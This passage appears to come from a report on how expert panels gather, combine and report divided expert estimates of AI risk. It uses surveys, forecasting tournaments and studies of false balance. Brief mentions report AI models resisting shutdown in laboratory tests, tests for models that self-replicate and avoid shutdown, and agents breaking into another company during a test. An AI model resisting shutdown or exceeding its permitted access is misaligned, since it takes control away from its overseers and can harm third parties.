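Real versions of the dispute also contain factual claims. Researchers can measure whether warnings about future disasters draw attention or money away from present harms, and whether a single policy, such as compulsory incident reporting, would help with both. If it would, the advisers could support it without agreeing on the discount rate.

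### The adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community.

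Over eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the greater attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

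The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. For example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening. She would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Her two possible future estimates average out at her present one, as they should:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

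Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer to such a question is worth about 5–10% as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

The question whose answer would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find models that could replicate themselves and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The disagreement is factual, but most of the data that would settle it will not exist by 2030.

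The two groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to 1,000 years and added outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. The median forecasts were then 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Both groups also thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, at 88% and 90% respectively. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. "Experts disagree about AI risk" is therefore a fair description of these groups' views about this century, but not about the next millennium.

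The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities. This last disagreement does not fit neatly under facts, concepts or values. It concerns facts, but the groups disagree about what counts as evidence for them, so more theory would persuade only the concerned group. The UN Panel's laboratory cases of models resisting shutdown are closer to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted.

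The groups' values were closer than one would expect from their probability estimates. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high".

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a small sample of people who disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how common either view is among experts. It is not unusual for participants in adversarial collaborations to fail to converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

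The groups' forecasting records don't yet favour either side. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* does not settle how much accuracy on questions about 2030 should count when judging forecasts for 2100.

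### Familiarity with safety research

Field asked whether experts who dismiss the risk know the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

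Many of the experts Field surveyed knew little about safety research. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain steps, such as self-preservation, help with almost any goal, or knew only the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest. Field describes two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent.

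Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments, but his evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read the safety literature, which would produce the same correlation. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology. Opinions barely changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The 10% response rate also weakens the evidence, since people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

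His figures also show how a survey can make a disagreement look sharper than it is. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. These answers are consistent, because someone can think that public estimates are too high and that the true risk still deserves attention. Reporting only the 43% would wrongly suggest that these people dismiss the risk.

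### The same question on a larger scale

Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, in which many guests discuss AI. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic, and looked for the claims where they conflicted. They then separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear once a root was resolved. The table regroups the roots into disagreements about facts, concepts and values, combining current facts, forecasts and causes in the top row. The conceptual share is what remains after subtracting the other categories.

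| Kind of disagreement | Extinction and other existential risks | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 85% | 93% | 60% |
| Conceptual | 4% | Under 1% | 7% |
| Value | 11% | 7% | 33% |

In the top row for existential risk, disputes about present facts made up 19% of all roots, compared with 26% for forecasts and 40% for causes. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), Bengio made a similar distinction at a United Nations event in September 2026 between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate. He said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

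The guests of one technology podcast do not represent experts as a whole. The companionship column is based on few arguments, so its high value share could be due to chance. Speakers also leave their values unstated more often than other premises, and the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but classifying a disagreement between two people is harder than extracting their arguments. Still, the result agrees with the adversarial collaboration, whose participants had weeks to uncover hidden values.

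### What two opposed camps share

Two widely read essays from April 2025 seemed to describe incompatible futures. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described superhuman AI arriving within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Later that year, authors from both sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

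The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Much of the apparent conflict over the word "normal" was therefore conceptual. The remaining factual disagreement is about whether and when such systems will arrive, and how fast they would change the world. Both sides also agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI with human goals, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should build the capacity to follow the industry.

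Without endorsing any of the proposals, a panel could report that the two camps share this common ground. An official would learn that some measures don't depend on who is right about timing, which would be hard to guess from a statement that experts disagree about AGI.

### Values in the decision that evidence is sufficient

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk. On Rudner's argument,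 a panel that tries to settle the facts and definitions and leave the values to governments will still make some value judgments itself.

Suppose a panel must write either that current models can help novices make biological weapons or that they can't. Let p be the probability that they can, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. The expected cost of writing "can't" is pM, and the expected cost of writing "can" is (1 − p)F. Writing "can" is therefore cheaper whenever

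p > F / (F + M).

The threshold is 10% if missing the danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. Two members who both put the probability of danger at 30% could therefore choose opposite sentences, although they agree about all the evidence.

The Safety Report's change of wording on biological weapons between 2024 and 2026 may partly reflect a different view of which mistake is worse.

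Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them, and let others decide how to act. Jeffrey added that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and that a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold for accepting it would suit them all. In the example, the panel would publish 30%. A health ministry with a threshold of 10% would act on it, and a trade ministry with a threshold of 50% would not.

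Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointed to judgements made much earlier in research, such as those in the study of dioxin, where pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. A pathologist who most fears missing a carcinogen has a reason to count borderline slides as tumours. Someone testing an AI model faces the same choice when it gives an ambiguous answer to a question about pathogens, and that choice affects any probability a panel later reports. In later work Douglas argued that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but that nobody may treat them as evidence.

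Jeffrey's advice also requires a probability to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. In its example, you know only that a die has a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1/6, which CSET calls belief, and at most 4/6, which it calls plausibility. A panel could report both limits when a single figure would hide how little its members know.

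The argument from inductive risk doesn't require a panel to recommend policy, but it implies that a report without recommendations still depends on value judgments. A panel persuaded by Rudner and Douglas could ask governments before drafting which errors they most want to avoid, and publish the threshold it uses for calling a risk established. Members could then disagree with the threshold without seeming to dispute the evidence. A panel persuaded by Jeffrey would avoid verdicts such as "established" or "safe", give probabilities or bounds, and explain how testers handled borderline results. This is practical for fraud but much harder for loss of control, because experts have no agreed method for estimating its probability.

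Either panel could use conditional sentences to compare present and later harms without choosing a discount rate. In the ministry example, it could write that the two programmes spare equal numbers if a government counts later losses in full, and that the fraud programme leads by 100,000 to about 61,000 if the government discounts them by 5% a year.

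## Collecting and combining expert estimates

A panel that wants to publish a probability has to get it from people, so the number depends on whom the panel asks, how it words the question and what it does with the answers. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting these judgements from experts. The usual alternative is for the panel to discuss the question until everyone accepts a figure, which tends to be close to the first one suggested, particularly if a senior member suggested it.

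Most elicitation procedures have the same steps:

1. The organisers choose the experts. A group assessing AI and biological weapons needs microbiologists and people who test AI models, and probably somebody who has studied why past weapons programmes failed.
2. They write questions that later events can answer. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is too vague. "Will an attack planned with an AI model's help kill at least 1,000 people before 2031?" is much better.
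3. Each expert answers alone.
4. The experts see one another's answers, usually without names, and discuss the reasons.
5. Each expert answers again, alone.
6. The organisers combine the final answers, or print them all.

Suppose three experts put a risk at 2% and a fourth puts it at 30%. In an open meeting, the fourth may keep quiet after hearing the others. If she wrote down her estimate beforehand, the organisers can ask her to explain it. She may know of an unpublished test, and then the others should raise their estimates. Or she may have counted accidents as well as attacks, and then the organisers should reword the question and ask everyone again.

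### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts who never meet fill in a questionnaire, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers, usually over two or three rounds. The organisers can stop once the answers settle, even if the experts still disagree.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts, over three rounds in late 2025, estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would turn catastrophic within five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance if current trends continue. Assuming governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, they still put five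 risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 above 5%.

In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against adding these figures up because the categories overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the 18 catastrophes could only happen together, the chance would be 10%. The separate figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

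Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that people in nuclear power or aviation would treat risks at this level as intolerable. The comparison is loose because the published probabilities cover both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, a far lower threshold equal to roughly a tenth of 1% of a year's world output.

The experts were also less united than the headline suggests. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, each expert named their top three concerns, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

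In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists forecasting something new.

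### The IDEA protocol

Delphi's anonymity protects junior members but makes it hard to ask a colleague what she meant. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which ecologists and statisticians in Australia did much to develop, lets experts talk to each other between two private estimates and doesn't require them to agree at the end.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, and then says how likely the range is to contain the true value. Giving the extremes first makes it harder to start from a favourite number and add a little on each side. Because experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers stretch or shrink the ranges to a common confidence level. For example, an expert with a best guess of 20 and a 60% range of 10 to 30 would get an 80% range of about 7 to 33.

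In a 2018 test, Victoria Hemming and colleagues split 76 people into eight groups, asked them to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, and later checked the forecasts against the results. The groups' pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals. Discussion and revision improved them further, partly because people found out that they had read the questions differently. Finding such differences would matter for AI, where experts mean very different things by "loss of control".

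### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving experts unequal weights. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers a set of test questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. A test question for an AI panel might be how many incidents a certain regulator recorded last year. For every question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

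Over ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth about nine times. If they contain it only five times, the expert gets a weight close to zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. Cooke's method also gives narrower ranges a higher score and multiplies the two scores, so an expert can't earn a high weight by giving very wide ranges.

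In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies. They weighted the experts in each study by their performance on 80% of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke has an obvious interest in this result, and the measure combines calibration with narrowness. The performance-weighted ranges were much narrower than the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated, which is not clearly an improvement for a panel worried about rare disasters.

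Weighting and discussion serve different purposes, and organisers can use both. The evidence for private estimates, structured discussion and pooling is good enough for panels to use them routinely. The case for weighting experts unequally depends on having test questions that resemble the real one. Such questions can be written for fraud or cyberattacks. For loss of control, the nearest test questions concern short-term AI progress, and the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on those. Cooke's weights would therefore do little to settle the dispute between the two groups.

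### How the rule changes the result

Suppose five experts finish with estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median, the middle estimate, is 5%. The mean is their sum divided by five:

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 13.2%.

For the geometric mean of the odds, a panel converts each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0358.

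Odds of 0.0358 correspond to a probability of about 3.5%. The mean of the same estimates is nearly four times as high. A ministry that acts on risks above 10% would act if given the mean, but not if given either of the other two figures. The table shows how the results change when one expert changes an answer.

| Estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
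| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 5% | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the five experts is right but can't tell which, and it is the figure to use for calculating expected losses. But the expert who answered 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points. The median limits the influence of extreme answers, although an expert who gives one may have noticed something the others missed.

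The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence consistently. If a finding doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds also double, whereas the odds implied by the mean rise by only 57%. However, a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero. In the 2022 tournament, seven people put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero.

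Forecasting research doesn't establish which rule to use for AI risk. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events to test a formula that takes the geometric mean of the odds and then pushes the result towards 0 or 100%. The formula beat several common rules. The reason for the adjustment is that people who each hold a different piece of the evidence should be surer together than any of them is alone. In the example, squaring the combined odds would cut the 3.5% to about 0.13%. Experts on AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments, so this reason hardly applies to them.

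A panel can avoid choosing a rule for combining estimates by printing the whole distribution. If a panel of five prints all five numbers, readers can calculate any average themselves and see whether one estimate accounts for most of the mean. With hundreds of experts, a panel can print a histogram or the share of estimates at or above each threshold, and release the anonymous answers. For example, in the latest survey of machine-learning researchers by the research project AI Impacts, 51% put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The second figure is more useful than any average to a ministry with a threshold of 25%.

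### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times, with between 352 respondents (in 2016) and 2,778 (in 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received that wording, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

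AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses and removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the same extinction question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

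The median doubled in just over a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in the fourth round gave 10% or more. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps well below it. It would therefore be misleading to say that researchers now think the risk is twice as high.

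The results were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. They show what researchers thought at the end of 2024, before OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had broken into another company during a test. A panel that quotes the results should say when the answers were collected.

### How wording moves the answer

In 2023 the organisers gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. One asked about future AI advances in general, one added "within the next 100 years", and one asked about extinction caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median estimate was 5% for the first two and 10% for the version about control.

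The median probability of extinction from losing control of advanced AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. Taken literally, these estimates are inconsistent, because the first outcome is one case of the second. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but chance is an unlikely explanation with several hundred people in each group. Naming a vivid cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. Limiting the question to 100 years should have lowered the estimate somewhat, but the median stayed the same.

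AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods counts four variants of the risk question, including a broader one about how good or bad the long-run effects of AI will be. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The organisers can reasonably say that the result is robust to wording, in the sense that no version produced a negligible estimate. But a panel that quotes only one version is choosing between 5% and 10%, which matters to a government whose threshold lies between them.

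Wording has a much larger effect on dates. In the fourth round, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition probably explain some of it.

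Portfolio cites a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents were significantly or extremely concerned about deepfakes. The 3% figure doesn't show that researchers dismiss existential risk, because it measures how many rank it first and not how likely they think it is.

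Answers to a well-designed question can still be misreported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly puts forecasting questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of LEAP panellists would later say that each one had most closely matched events. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario itself, and corrected it after a critic objected.

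When a survey asks experts what percentage of panellists will judge in 2030 that AI progress matched a "rapid" scenario, an answer of 23% can reflect different beliefs. One expert may be certain that progress will fall between two scenarios and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. Another may see a 23% chance that all panellists will call it rapid and a 77% chance that none will. Only the second thinks a majority might choose the rapid scenario. The question is useful because the answer can be checked in 2030, but reports of the result have to keep its awkward wording so that readers don't take 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

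### Who answers

At the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields spent several months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. IDM's article on the Delphi study mentions the tournament and puts the risk of extinction "near 3 per cent". That is the experts' figure, and the article omits the superforecasters' figure, which was about eight times lower.

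Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers LEAP's April and May 2026 wave, superforecasters expected AI to manage software tasks of eight hours or more by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. A panel that consulted only one of these groups would lean towards faster progress or greater danger depending on which it picked.

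People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, whose answers ranked about fourth highest among roughly 15 earlier estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in that field, gave a median estimate of 25%.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
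|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Machine-learning authors | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Machine-learning authors | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

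The highest median estimate is more than 60 times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from whether the estimates count disempowerment as well as extinction, and part from the date. Much of the rest probably comes from who was asked. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but most have no particular skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have track records only on questions that resolve within a few years. A panel can justify asking any of these groups if it names the group beside the estimate.

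The people who respond to a survey may differ from those invited. About 10% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would make up only about 34% of everyone invited, and the median for the whole group would be below 10%. If sceptics were more likely to respond, the survey median would instead be too low. In 2023 the organisers checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could compare only observable characteristics, which do not include researchers' private opinions about extinction.

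Portfolio reports that the invitation list probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that surveys also attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. This optimism could raise or lower their estimates of danger, since a person who expects powerful AI soon may be more hopeful or more afraid.

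Stronger self-selection can outweigh other influences on survey estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample of any wider group. But the organisers had also changed the question to refer to "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of a blank, and AI capabilities had advanced in the meantime, so selection can't explain the whole difference.

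SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a 2026 series of interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. The producers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that the sample is unrepresentative, so an average of the estimates would not be a reliable measure of what company insiders think. The interviews are still useful for the reasons people give.

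A panel short of time might consider asking AI models instead of experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10%, the same as the researchers' in late 2024, but their answers varied far less. The 241 answers may contain little more information than a few, because developers train their models on much the same text, which includes news coverage of these surveys. The narrow spread is especially misleading, because a panel that used it would report a near-consensus that does not exist among the researchers.

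Some experts decline to give any number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University said 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and another group said too little is known to make an estimate. A median leaves out that last group, but a panel can include them by reporting how many declined, and why, alongside the distribution of the other answers.

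## Reporting a range of views without false balance

Panels with no survey to quote often report disagreement as "some experts think X, others think Y", which doesn't tell readers how many experts hold each view. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) used two results from a University of Chicago poll of leading American economists that both fit this description. In one, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. In the other, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt the job prospects of low-skilled workers, and 36% disagreed.

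The sentence also leaves out how strong the evidence for each view is and who counts as an expert. The "others" could be economists who have spent decades studying employment records, or engineers who have read about those records.

Suppose 90 of 100 experts put a risk at 1% and the other 10 put it at 30%, for a mean of 3.9%. If a panel writes that some experts put the risk at 1% and others at 30%, it creates false balance, because a reader may assume the two camps are equal and arrive at 15.5%. If the panel writes that experts put the risk at about 1%, it makes the opposite error and presents a majority view as unanimous. A government that gives every expert equal weight should take a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%, but not one that is worthwhile only above 10%. False balance would lead it to take both precautions, and false unanimity would lead it to take neither.

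### Climate change in American newspapers

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for false balance in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They randomly sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming that these papers published between 1988 and 2002, and coded how each treated two questions.

The first was whether humans contribute to warming, which 340 of the articles covered. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain all the warming. Another 35% included both views but emphasised human causes, which was closest to what the IPCC reported. About 6% presented only the case for human causes, and another 6% emphasised doubts about that case.

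In 1988 and 1989 most coverage emphasised human causes, but the papers shifted to balanced coverage in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first assessment. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this to politics and to a small group of sceptics who had become regular sources. According to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, a follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers' coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

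Boykoff and Boykoff also coded what articles reported about action on warming. About 78% gave similar attention to urgent, mandatory measures and to cautious, voluntary ones. They count this as bias too, because they think scientists agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff conflate what the science says with what people ought to do about it. This is a good objection, because part of their evidence for a consensus on action is a climate convention that governments negotiated, and whether mandatory cuts are worth their cost is partly a question of values. Boykoff and Boykoff may therefore have presented a false unanimity about action.

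### What readers take from one expert on each side

Koehler tested how readers respond to balanced comments when they already know how opinion is actually split. In three studies, nearly 800 Americans estimated the scores that a review website had given to ten films. Everyone saw how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some people also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. They distinguished the five good films from the five mediocre ones less clearly than people who saw only the counts. The difference between the groups was fairly small in the first two studies (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59), where participants had to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skip it.

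A fourth study, with 402 people, used the economists' poll. Each participant saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. On the carbon tax, one economist called the case "as clear as economics gets", and the other thought a sufficient tax was not feasible worldwide.

The comments made participants perceive less agreement on the two statements with a large majority, but made little difference on the two that divided the economists. They also made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement on the statements with a large majority to guide government policy. The effects were small, with the one on perceived agreement accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings that the study's other factors didn't explain.

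Participants could have used the percentages to correct for the comments. The percentages imply that two randomly chosen economists have about an 87% chance of holding the same opinion on the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²), and about a 35% chance on the minimum wage. Participants who read the comments still distinguished less clearly between high-agreement and low-agreement statements when they estimated this chance. The comments had no reliable effect when participants predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree, perhaps because they could answer that question directly from the percentages.

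In the third film study, some people read excerpts from two typical reviews instead of the two extremes. On average, they rated the critics' agreement at 4.48, compared with 3.63 for people who saw only the counts and 2.53 for those who read the extremes. A panel that quotes two mainstream experts may therefore make a field look more united than it is.

Koehler's participants earned 25 cents for about five minutes' work, so officials who read assessments for a living may do better. But a study of vaccine news coverage found a similar effect. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles. Those who read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that there was no link and more likely to think experts were divided.

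### Stating the weight of evidence

One remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a writer describes the competing views and says which one most of the evidence and most experts support. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and a colleague (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* (2016) reports a more modest benefit, with such statements removing some of the uncertainty readers perceive.

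Koehler's and Imundo's results can both hold because they made different comparisons. Koehler compared exact percentages alone with percentages plus comments, and the comments still affected participants. Imundo compared contrarian views with and without a statement of the consensus. If a report quotes opposing experts, adding the split in expert opinion helps, and giving the split without the quotations may work better still.

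Having more people speak for the majority seems to help less. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease, with either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. They found no evidence that the five-to-one majority protected viewers' attitudes, even when every guest spoke. A short explanation of false balance before the discussion reduced the deniers' influence, although the researchers claim this only for highly educated people such as university students.

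Correcting what readers think experts believe may not change the readers' own beliefs or what they support. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* cites an experiment in which messages about the scientific consensus had no effect on support for climate policies. This matters more to a campaigner than to a panel, whose job is to make sure readers know what the experts think.

### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

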